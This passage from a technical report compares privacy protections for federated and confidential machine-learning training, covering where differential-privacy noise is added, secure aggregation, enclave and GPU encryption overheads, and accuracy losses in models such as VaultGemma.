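| Who adds the noise | Total noise, 3 participants | Total noise, 10,000 participants | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, after summing | 50 | 50 | Every exact update |
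| Coordinator, with secure aggregation | 50 | 50 | The exact sum |
| Each participant, in full | 87 | 5,000 | Noisy updates |
| Each participant, in shares, with secure aggregation | 50 | 50 | The noisy sum |

Total independent noise grows with the square root of the number of draws, so if 10,000 participants each add full noise, the total is 100 times as large as one draw. Near and Darais call it the local model when each person adds noise to their own data. Apple used this model to estimate the popularity of emojis, but the results were useful only for the most popular ones.

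A hospital can add noise on behalf of all its patients, who already trust it with their records. In GovTech Singapore's reference setup, each participant runs DP-SGD itself, so the coordinator receives updates that already contain noise. For three hospitals, it may be reasonable to accept 87 instead of 50 to avoid having to trust the coordinator.

Adding noise in shares avoids that extra noise. Each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 29, and the three draws combine to 50. But if hospitals B and C collude, they can subtract their own noise and leave only A's. In the 100-round example, the epsilon protecting A's patients would rise from 2.5 to about 4.5. To prevent this, each hospital would have to add noise with the full standard deviation of 50, which brings the total back to 87. Shares work much better with thousands of participants, where a few colluders make little difference.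 But if participants drop out, their noise is lost, so everyone needs to add some extra in advance.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained models for its phone keyboard. For two of them, Google combined secure aggregation with noise added by the coordinator. This hides individual updates, but it relies on the coordinator to add the noise and not to misuse the exact sum.

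### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Suppose the hospitals want to add their gradients for the first weight, which are 2, 4 and 0, without showing them to the coordinator. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. A and B choose 37, A and C choose 81, and B and C choose 15. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it from its own. If a result falls outside that range, the hospital adds or subtracts 100 until it fits.

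| Hospital | True value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +37, +81 | 20 |
| B | 4 | −37, +15 | 82 |
| C | 0 | −81, −15 | 4 |

The coordinator adds 20, 82 and 4 to get 106, then subtracts 100 to get 6, the correct total. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel. The coordinator can't learn anything about A's value from the 20 alone, because any value from 0 to 99 could have produced it with the right masks.

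Real systems do this for every weight, with much larger numbers. Each pair of hospitals can create its masks from a Diffie–Hellman exchange like the one in TLS, and the coordinator usually passes the public keys between them. The hospitals should sign those keys, because a dishonest coordinator could otherwise substitute its own and work out the masks.

If C disconnects before sending its number, its masks don't cancel. The coordinator would get 20 + 82 = 102, or 2 after subtracting 100, although A and B's true total is 6. Practical protocols therefore give the other participants backup pieces of the secrets so they can help remove the leftover masks.

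Masks work on whole numbers, so participants scale and round their updates. Rounding can make a clipped update slightly longer than *C*, which would weaken the DP guarantee. Xu and colleagues' software repeats the random rounding until the length is within a limit the proof allows.

### Protecting a record, a person or an institution

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but a patient may have several. Near and Darais consider the choice of what to protect, called the unit of privacy, more important in many ways than epsilon. They recommend protecting everything a person contributes unless there is a good reason not to.

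Bun and Steinke show that protecting a group of *k* records multiplies ρ by *k*². In the 100-round example, a patient with five scans has a ρ of 3.125 instead of 0.125, which gives an epsilon of about 15 instead of 2.5. To protect patients rather than scans, the hospital can combine all of a patient's gradients and clip the result to *C*, or limit the number of records per patient and add more noise. Neither method fully covers a patient who has records at two hospitals, unless the hospitals coordinate their limits.

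Some data has no obvious owner. Near and Darais give the example of an email that one person writes about another, where it is unclear whose privacy is at stake.

A hospital may also want to hide facts about itself, such as an unusually high infection rate. A guarantee for single records gives it almost no protection, because its 100 records together multiply ρ by 10,000. The federation could instead clip each hospital's whole update to *C* and add noise to the sum. With only three hospitals and σ at 20, the noise in each weight would have a standard deviation of 20*C*. The three updates together could change that weight by at most 3*C*, so the model would learn almost nothing.

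The same approach can work for phones. Xu and colleagues clip the whole update from each device and combine updates from about 6,500 devices per round. Their guarantee therefore covers everything on one device, and someone who types on two phones counts as two units.

### DP-FTRL

The sampling proof assumes that the coordinator chooses devices uniformly at random. It can't do this with phones, because a phone can take part only when it meets conditions such as being on a charger and an unmetered network. Xu and colleagues use DP-FTRL, whose guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling. FTRL stands for "follow the regularized leader", a way of setting the weights from the running total of updates.

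DP-SGD adds fresh noise every round, so the running total after seven rounds contains seven noise draws. DP-FTRL arranges the rounds in a tree and adds one draw to each block of rounds. Its total after seven rounds is the sum of three blocks (rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7), so it contains only three draws. After 1,023 rounds, it contains 10 draws, compared with 1,023 for DP-SGD.

Each update belongs to several blocks (four in a tree of eight rounds), so each block needs more noise than a single round of DP-SGD would for the same guarantee. Over a long run, the method is still worth using when the coordinator can't sample at random.

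The guarantee also depends on how often a device takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns, so Google puts a timer on each device. With a million devices and 6,500 taking part in each round, the gap can't exceed about 153 rounds. In a run of 3,000 rounds, a device might take part about 20 times.

Hospitals, by contrast, take part in every round and can sample their own records at random, so DP-SGD is the more natural choice for them.

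### Comparing two guarantees

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the NIST guidelines in March 2025, under the same title as the draft. NIST says the changes make the language more precise. The draft arranges its criteria in a pyramid in which each layer depends on those beneath it. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top. Below them are the algorithm, its accuracy and bias, and the security of the system. The base includes whom the participants have to trust and whether anyone needed to collect the data.

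An epsilon is hard to interpret without the other terms of the guarantee. For the worked example, the full statement is an epsilon of 2.5 at a delta of 0.00001, for adding or removing one record, over all 100 rounds, with a trusted coordinator. Bun and Steinke instead compare datasets that differ by replacing one record. A replacement can move the clipped sum by 2*C*, so the same run would have an epsilon of 5.3 under their definition.

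Delta matters just as much. In an example from Near and Darais, a procedure with a ρ of 0.1 has an epsilon of 1.45 at a delta of 0.01 and 4.39 at a delta of 10<sup>−20</sup>. They recommend publishing ρ or its equivalent so readers can convert two guarantees to the same delta before comparing them.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

DP limits what a model's weights reveal about any one record, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies the weights from using the model. The privacy protection can also fail if the thief takes a checkpoint that includes the noise generator's random seed, because the thief may be able to recreate the noise and subtract it. DP doesn't protect the original records either, so it doesn't help if a hospital leaks them.

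Clipping reduces the effect of poisoning but doesn't stop it. In the first section, machine C reversed the company's whole update by sending (−12, −5). If the training software clips that to a length of 2.5, it becomes about (−2.3, −1). The total with the other two clipped gradients is then (1.7, −0.5), compared with an honest total of (4, 1.5). The first weight now moves in the right direction, but the second still moves the wrong way. An attacker with many records or false identities can do more, since the limit applies to each one separately. Secure aggregation makes clipping harder to enforce because the coordinator can't see whether a participant clipped its update.

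A model trained with DP can still reveal facts that many records share. If it learns that a certain gene raises the risk of a disease, an insurer could use that against a person with the gene who was never in the data. DP also does little to hide a secret that appears in thousands of records, such as a password that staff pasted into patient notes, because removing one copy hardly changes the model.

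The proof covers the algorithm, and the program that implements it may behave differently. Near and Darais warn that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can vanish when a program adds it to a very large number. They advise using well-tested libraries instead of writing new ones.

A company may also leave out the noise deliberately, because noise usually makes the model less accurate. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to cheat, such as skipping the clipping, using larger batches than declared, or reusing the same noise in several steps. It also cites a report that one component of Apple's DP system was set to upload data with the protection turned off. The weights alone can't prove that a program added the right noise, so the evidence has to come from the training process.

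## How much training time encryption and enclaves cost

Mutual TLS, disk encryption and trusted execution environments (TEEs) make training slower but don't change what a model learns. Published slowdowns range from a few percent to more than fortyfold. On a confidential GPU, calculations run at close to full speed. Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands across the TEE's boundary, and the number of crossings often matters more than the amount of data.

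### Three participants in SGX enclaves

In *A Performance Analysis for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella, Colonnelli and colleagues (2024) added the protections one at a time to measure how much each slowed training. They ran a coordinator and three participants on four servers with a 100 Gb/s network. The participants trained image classifiers for 100 rounds, making one pass through their data per round. They used CPUs because SGX doesn't cover GPUs.

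The team tested ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights in 68 layers) and MobileNetV3-Small (1.5 million weights in 210 layers) on three standard collections of small images. They ran the federated learning software OpenFL inside Gramine, a library that stands in for the operating system so that an unmodified program can run in an enclave. Gramine also works without an enclave, so the team could separate the training time added by Gramine from the time added by SGX.

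These are the training times in hours and minutes for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photos in ten categories:

| Setup | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Small |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2:01 | 1:38 |
| Gramine, no enclave | 3:33 | 1:54 |
| Gramine in an SGX enclave | 3:36 | 2:24 |
| Enclave and disk encryption | 3:41 | 2:26 |
| Enclave and TLS | 3:53 | 2:37 |
| Enclave, TLS and disk encryption | 4:07 | 2:38 |

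The team then fitted a simple formula to the results from all three collections. It treats each protection as adding a fixed share of the unprotected time *T*<sub>0</sub>:

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × (1 + *C*<sub>Gramine</sub> + *C*<sub>SGX</sub> + *C*<sub>disk</sub> + *C*<sub>TLS</sub>)

| Share of unprotected time added | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Gramine | 0.754 | 0.282 |
| SGX | 0.056 | 0.330 |
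| Disk encryption | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| TLS | 0.197 | 0.133 |
| Total | 1.053 | 0.785 |

By this formula, ResNet-18 takes about 2.05 times as long to train with full protection, and MobileNetV3-Small about 1.79 times as long. The paper describes the overhead as at most twofold, but in its slowest case, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, training went from 1:54 to 4:11, or 2.2 times as long.

For ResNet-18, the enclave hardware added less than 6% to training time, and Gramine accounted for most of the remaining overhead. Casella and colleagues think ResNet-18 puts more strain on Gramine's memory management because it is the larger model. MobileNetV3-Small has three times as many layers, which means more disk and network operations in OpenFL. The processor has to leave the enclave and return for each of these operations.

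Training time also depended on the number of threads. PyTorch started eight per processor core, and their reserved memory could exceed the enclave's 16 GB. The team got the best times with 40 threads, so anyone who runs the same software without tuning it should expect a larger slowdown.

The 4 or 5% slowdown from disk encryption is close to the noise in the measurements. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 finished training nine minutes sooner with disk encryption than without it, which the team attributes to SGX's sensitivity to small system changes. The figure is plausible, because it falls within the expected range of 1 to 10% given in Gramine's documentation, but it is not precise.

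### The cost of TLS on its own

Casella and colleagues tested TLS only inside the enclave, so their figure of 0.197 includes any extra work TLS causes for Gramine and SGX. It is probably too high for an ordinary server.

In each round, TLS raised ResNet-18's communication time from about 7.4 to 11 seconds. Encrypting the data can't explain this increase, because the model is only 43 MB and would take about 3 milliseconds to encrypt at the 13.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for one core of a newer processor. TLS added about twice as much time per round, 7.4 seconds, for MobileNetV3-Small, which is about a seventh of the size.

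OpenFL's participants request the model one layer at a time, so the model with more layers needs more messages. The time TLS adds here seems to depend mainly on the number of messages, so software that sent the whole model at once would probably lose much less time.

Communication accounts for only part of the added time. It took an extra 3.6 seconds per round, or six minutes over 100 rounds, but TLS made the ResNet-18 runs 10 to 25 minutes longer. The team also saw TLS slow the computation slightly and couldn't explain why.

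Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, repeated the experiment with Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine and doesn't need Gramine. The new tests also included TLS without a TEE, which added one to eight minutes (2 to 13%) to runs of roughly an hour.

Fitted estimates put the training time added by TLS at 7.9% for ResNet-18 and 6.5% for MobileNetV3-Small. TDX added 12.6% and 24.5%, respectively. Together, they added about 21% for ResNet-18 and 31% for MobileNetV3-Small. These totals exclude disk encryption, which Casella didn't test.

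The higher TDX figure depends heavily on one run. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, TDX increased MobileNetV3-Small's training time from 53 to 76 minutes, or 43%. On the other two datasets, the increase was 16 to 18%. Casella suggests that the model's operations may not suit the hardware well, but that wouldn't explain why the same model did so much worse on one dataset. Repeated runs would show whether the result was a fluke.

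TDX seems to add much less training time than SGX with Gramine, but the two were tested on different hardware. The TDX servers had newer processors with 64 cores instead of 40, and even without protection, training on them took only a little over half as long as on the older servers. Nobody ran SGX on the newer servers. Still, Gramine added the most time in the ResNet-18 tests, and TDX runs without it, so much of the improvement probably comes from removing Gramine.

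Neither paper separates mutual TLS from TLS that authenticates only the server. The difference in training time should be tiny over a long run, because the client's certificate adds work only to the handshake.

### Encrypting every step of all-reduce

GPUs in a cluster exchange gradients at every training step instead of once per round, so any overhead per message adds up much faster. Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California studied this overhead in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). They trained six models on two, four and eight GPUs, with a full copy of the model on each GPU.

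NVIDIA hadn't yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote their own GPU code to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients, and added it to ordinary training. The slowdowns they report come from this emulation.

Ring all-reduce on four GPUs takes six steps, three in each of its two laps around the ring. At every step, each GPU has to encrypt the chunk it sends and decrypt the chunk it receives. In the first lap, it has to decrypt the chunk before it can add its own numbers. In the second lap, the GPUs pass along the finished sums, which they also have to decrypt and re-encrypt because each pair of GPUs encrypts its traffic separately.

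One all-reduce therefore takes 12 cryptographic operations per GPU. For *n* GPUs, the number is 4(*n* − 1).

PyTorch also splits the gradient into groups and starts an all-reduce for each group while the GPU is still computing the rest. This normally hides the communication behind the computation. If there are *k* groups, each GPU performs

4*k*(*n* − 1)

operations per training step. ResNet-50, an image model, needs five groups, which means 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, needs 142 groups and 1,704 operations.

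On four GPUs, encryption made a training step 8.68 times as long on average. The step took 3.29 times as long for ResNet-50 and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and GPT-2 XL rose to 81.8 times, which means encryption accounted for nearly all of GPT-2 XL's step time.

These slowdowns come mostly from the number of operations. When the team went from two GPUs to four, each GPU sent only 1.5 times as much data (by the ring formula in the first section), but the number of operations and the time spent on encryption both tripled.

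Sending fewer, larger groups should therefore help. For GPT-2 XL, Lee and colleagues increased the group size from 44 MB to 430 MB, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to nine. Encryption added only 1.6 times as much time to each transfer, so the total time it added fell by about 90%. Doubling the group size again reduced the number of transfers only to eight and made each one much slower, so the total rose.

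With the best setting, training GPT-2 XL took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. The paper also reports that larger transfers made the four-GPU run 7.31 times faster. These figures are inconsistent, because a 7.31-fold improvement on a 41.6-fold slowdown would leave a slowdown of 5.7, not 3.03. Larger transfers clearly help, but the size of the remaining slowdown on four GPUs is uncertain.

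The test conditions also exaggerated the worst results. GPT-2 XL processed one example per GPU at a time, so each GPU did little computation for each full gradient it exchanged. With a larger batch, the same amount of encryption would have taken up a smaller share of the training time.

Lee and colleagues compared their code with a real confidential GPU, an NVIDIA H100. The times differed by an average of 1.3% for the language models and by up to 16% for the image models. The test used only one GPU, so it checked the encryption between the processor and the GPU but not the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

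NVIDIA left this traffic unencrypted on Hopper, the H100's generation, for performance reasons, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the company's confidential GPUs. The emulation is therefore best read as a warning about encrypting the traffic in software, not as a prediction of the speed of Blackwell's encryption hardware.

### Eight GPUs with real confidential hardware

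Asad and Grunseid measured training on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each job with and without confidential mode on the same machine and disks. Turning the mode on also put the job in a TDX virtual machine, so the results include the time added by protecting both the GPUs and the processor.

A 41-billion-weight model took 15.8 seconds per step instead of 13.95, an increase of 13%. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16, an increase of 11%. Asad and Grunseid put the increase in step time for training with bf16, a common 16-bit number format, at 10 to 13%.

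They also trained the 41-billion-weight model with FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up calculations. Confidential mode lengthened each step by 24%, from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds. They explain that FP8 shortens the calculations but not the communication, so communication takes up more of each step. But even without confidential mode, the FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step. Something else was slowing this run down, so 24% may not be typical of FP8 training.

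Verma and Drean (2026) reported larger slowdowns in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* They work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs. They fine-tuned existing models on eight Hopper H200 GPUs and eight Blackwell B300 GPUs, using both full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

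Their results show throughput, the work done per second, falling by 18 to 32%. A job that loses 32% of its throughput takes 48% longer. The table converts these losses so that both studies use the same measure.

| Study | GPUs | Training job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43-billion-weight mixture of experts | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-weight model, bf16 | 13% |
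| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-weight model, FP8 | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |

Confidential.ai and Tinfoil both sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that it adds little training time. Tinfoil's higher figures are somewhat more believable because they go against that interest. But Verma and Drean ran each training job only once in each mode, so small differences between their results may be due to chance.

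NVIDIA has a similar interest. Verma and Drean point out that the company promises "nearly identical throughput" on Blackwell in its technical brief without publishing the measurements behind the claim. NVIDIA later published benchmarks showing little overhead, but they cover inference, or running a finished model. They are a poor guide to training, where GPUs exchange much more data with each other.

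### Why the results differ

The largest gap, between the emulated 41.6-fold slowdown and the 13% on Blackwell, comes partly from the hardware. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, Blackwell's built-in encryption reduced the speed of large transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18%. Lee and colleagues instead used general-purpose GPU code that spent a large fixed time on each transfer.

Newer hardware isn't always faster in confidential mode, though. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode, which encrypts the commands that start a calculation, raised the time to issue one from 7.4 to 26 microseconds on Blackwell. That is 3.5 times as long, compared with about twice as long on Hopper. They don't know why the slowdown is larger on Blackwell.

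Some delays are the same for small and large messages, so they slow small transfers proportionally more. Asad and Grunseid found that a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean measured 10 to 15 extra microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt this traffic, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean suspect setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect.

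That finding conflicts with Asad and Grunseid's explanation that encrypted communication between GPUs causes the whole training slowdown. Their own measurements also suggest another cause. Confidential mode reduced the speed of all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB/s, a 16% drop (their table lists it as 10%), so all-reduce takes 19% longer. This alone would lengthen the whole step by 13% only if all-reduce took up about 70% of an unprotected step. Fixed delays probably account for part of the 13%.

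The slowdown from encryption and enclaves also depends on how a job divides its model. Asad and Grunseid split each layer of their 41-billion-weight model across all eight GPUs, a method called tensor parallelism. The GPUs have to combine their partial results in every layer, so they communicate constantly.

In ordinary training, the switch that connects the GPUs can add up their partial results. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switch as untrusted, so the switch can't read the numbers and the GPUs have to add them instead. Blackwell therefore gives better protection than Hopper, whose confidential mode trusts the switch, but it loses an optimization that helps tensor parallelism in particular.

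Lee and colleagues also tested fully sharded data parallelism, which stores only part of the model on each GPU. On two GPUs, encryption made GPT-2 XL's training step 21% longer, a much smaller increase than when each GPU held a full copy. They didn't report results for this method on four or eight GPUs, where the slowdown could be larger.

LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning because it requires less computation per step but nearly as many commands. Verma and Drean argue that fixed overhead then takes up a larger share of the time. Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts model had much shorter steps than their other model but a slightly smaller slowdown, so step length isn't the only factor.

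Software can reduce the number of commands by recording a sequence and replaying it with a single command. In Asad and Grunseid's artificial test of text generation, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41-fold to 1.04-fold. Training code can do the same when its steps follow a fixed pattern, but neither study measured how much this would reduce the slowdown in training.

Differences in software may also explain why inference results vary widely. Verma and Drean report an 8% loss of throughput for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H200. For the same model and hardware, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 35 to 63%, with the lowest figure for the largest batches. The version of the encryption library also matters, and NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it makes better use of the processor's instructions.

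Simple testing mistakes can also produce large errors. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% slowdown for a job when the true slowdown was 2%, because an earlier program had left the GPU in a bad state. After that, they restarted the machine before each run.

### Startup, checkpoints and memory

Attestation adds time only occasionally. Schambach and colleagues ran it 100 times on a TDX virtual machine and its GPU, and it took an average of 1.16 seconds. At that speed, repeating attestation before each of 100 training rounds would add only about two minutes to a run. The machine being checked and the software checking it were on the same server, so a real federation would also have network delays.

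Moving data between the processor and a GPU is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured speeds of 3.5 to about 10 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s normally. Loading the 95 GB checkpoint described in the first section onto a GPU would take 10 to 27 seconds instead of about two. That delay hardly matters for a job that restarts a few times a day, but slow transfers matter more if the job keeps part of the model in the processor's memory and moves it back and forth at every step.

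Programmers usually speed up such transfers with pinned memory, which stays at a fixed location so the GPU can read it directly. Verma and Drean found that pinned memory was slower than ordinary memory in confidential mode. Its transfer speed fell from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while that of ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15 GB/s. Training code optimized for normal GPUs may therefore need changes.

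Confidential mode also reserves 700 MB of each B200's memory of about 183 GB. It didn't increase power draw in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The GPUs sometimes drew less power because they spent more time waiting, but a longer run can use more energy in total.

### Training across several servers

All the GPU measurements come from single servers, but training a large language model takes many. No published benchmark appears to cover confidential training across several GPU servers, so it's unclear whether the 10 to 13% figure holds for a cluster like the 504-GPU one Upstage used.

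The slowdown is likely to be greater there, because confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's version of RDMA for GPU memory. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *GPUDirect RDMA in CC mode* cites the company's release notes for this restriction and asks whether NVIDIA plans to remove it.

Without the direct path, a gradient has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a processor and a GPU uses the slow encrypted path.

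As a rough example, a model with 7 billion weights has a 14 GB gradient in a 16-bit format. If the eight GPUs in each server first combine their gradients and divide up the result, each GPU sends up to 3.5 GB to other servers per step. A 400 Gb/s network card can carry that in 0.07 seconds. The encrypted path takes at least 0.35 seconds at 10 GB/s and at least 1 second at 3.5 GB/s. How much this slows training depends on how long a step takes and how much of the transfer the software can overlap with computation.

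The overhead matters much less for a federation of hospitals. If each hospital trains on one server and sends one update per round, the slow path adds only a few seconds, even for a 14 GB update.

The planned remedy is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device, such as a GPU or network card, and then give it direct access to protected memory. The hardware encrypts the data in transit, so the processor no longer has to copy and encrypt it in software. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, they could exchange data directly again.

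The processor has to support TDISP too. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO, but Schambach and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs don't yet work with either. Asad and Grunseid's system doesn't support TDISP, which they describe as a future direction. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists its newer Rubin platform as supporting confidential computing, but there are no published training times for it yet.

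The Turin, Blackwell and Tinfoil experiments all used Intel's SGX or TDX, so a team that plans to train on AMD's SEV-SNP would have to measure the slowdown itself.

### The price of confidential instances

When a team rents GPUs by the hour, a run that takes 13% longer costs 13% more at the same hourly price. If the provider also charged, say, 10% more per hour for confidential mode, the run would cost about 24% more in total.

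The actual surcharge for confidential mode is hard to find. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, offers this mode only through reserved contracts, so a customer can't rent a confidential server for an afternoon to test a training job. Since measured slowdowns range from 11 to 48% even on one server, a team should ask for a short trial of its own job before it signs a long contract.

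## What differential privacy costs in accuracy and computation

Unlike encryption and enclaves, differential privacy (DP) changes the finished model. The noise it adds during training makes the model's predictions less accurate, and the usual remedy, very large batches, takes far more computation. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how much data a team has, and published results range from almost no loss to a model no better than guessing.

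### Why private training needs large batches

With a batch of *B* records, the noise on each weight of DP-SGD's average gradient has a standard deviation of

σ*C* / *B*

VaultGemma is a language model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely with DP. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports a σ of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 examples, so the noise on each weight was about 0.0000012*C*. The length of the whole noise vector is greater by a factor of about 31,600, the square root of the number of weights, so it was about 0.04*C*. The average clipped gradient can't be longer than *C* and is usually much shorter, because examples pull in different directions. With a batch of 1,024 and the same σ, the noise vector would be about 19*C* long, far longer than the gradient.

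A smaller batch also samples each record less often, so it needs a smaller σ for the same epsilon. This only partly makes up the difference, because epsilon rises steeply once σ falls well below 1. Increasing the batch size eventually stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the batch size at which this happens grows roughly in proportion to *N*√(ε/*T*), where *N* is the number of people in the data and *T* is the number of steps. A team with ten times as much data can therefore use a batch about ten times as large before reaching that limit.

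Clipping also makes memory a problem because it requires a separate gradient for each example. One gradient for a billion-weight model takes 2 GB in a 16-bit format, so storing the half a million needed for each update would take about a petabyte. Google used 2,048 processors, each processing four examples at a time, 64 times per update. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 for each weight, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for non-private training.

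### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computation spent on it. McKenna and colleagues fitted one for private training using BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights on about 3.3 billion words, at 18 noise levels. The privacy guarantee has a delta of 10<sup>−8</sup> and assumes that each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens.

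With 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private one. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, the error barely improves beyond about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. After that, only data from more people or a larger epsilon helps. Training a billion-weight model efficiently would take data from about a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

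Even at an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection, the best balance between model size and data was closer to the balance for an epsilon of 1 than to the balance for ordinary training.

McKenna and colleagues used a batch size of 1,024 throughout and calculated the effect of larger batches, assuming that the noise in the average gradient is what matters. Training VaultGemma tested that approach at scale. The model's final error was within 1% of the prediction from a revised version of the law.

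### VaultGemma and its non-private relatives

Google trained VaultGemma on a 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once. The mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. Under the simplest rule for groups, protecting seven copies together raises epsilon from 2 to 14 and delta by a much larger factor.

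| Test | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer design than the private model, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

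The trivia score falls furthest, which fits a later result. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write Wikipedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has twice as many weights but was trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the real articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

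### Fine-tuning a public model

Most teams start from a public model and use DP only while fine-tuning it on private data. The model has already learned general language patterns, so it has less to learn from the private data. LoRA also shortens the noise vector because it trains so few weights. *DP-SelFT* (2026) restricts the noisy updates to certain parts of the model. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses in performance from fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with DP.

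Recent results are less encouraging. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with LoRA on 75,000 examples and some planted secrets. The private runs used an epsilon of 5 and a delta of 0.00001, with privacy defined per training example.

| Model | News topics, no DP | News topics, ε = 5 | Logical inference, no DP | Logical inference, ε = 5 |
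|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

Guessing would score 25% on the news task and 33% on the inference task, so private fine-tuning left VaultGemma with no measurable skill at inference. Clipping without noise barely changed accuracy and often raised it slightly, so the noise caused nearly all the loss. A careful team would probably lose less accuracy than these figures suggest. To keep the comparison fair, Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate for every run and a batch of 64, about 8,000 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

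Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, with a 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so the model trained at an epsilon of 8 had learned nothing measurable about these topics, though it retained its knowledge of older ones. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model fits text, was often better for the private models, so a team that checks only perplexity could miss the loss in accuracy.

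GPT-J lost 6.1 points on AI topics and 2.6 on science topics when it was fine-tuned privately at an epsilon of 8. VaultGemma, which was trained privately from scratch, trailed Gemma 3 by 8.7 points on AI topics and 10.9 on science topics. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to lower scores less than private training from scratch, though the two comparisons involve different models and epsilons.

### Medical models and federations

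*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models often stay clinically acceptable at an epsilon near 10, especially for imaging, but often lose substantial accuracy near 1. These examples come from the review. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50%.

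| Data and measure | No DP | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUROC | 90% | 87% (ε = 7.9) | 84% (ε = 0.5) |
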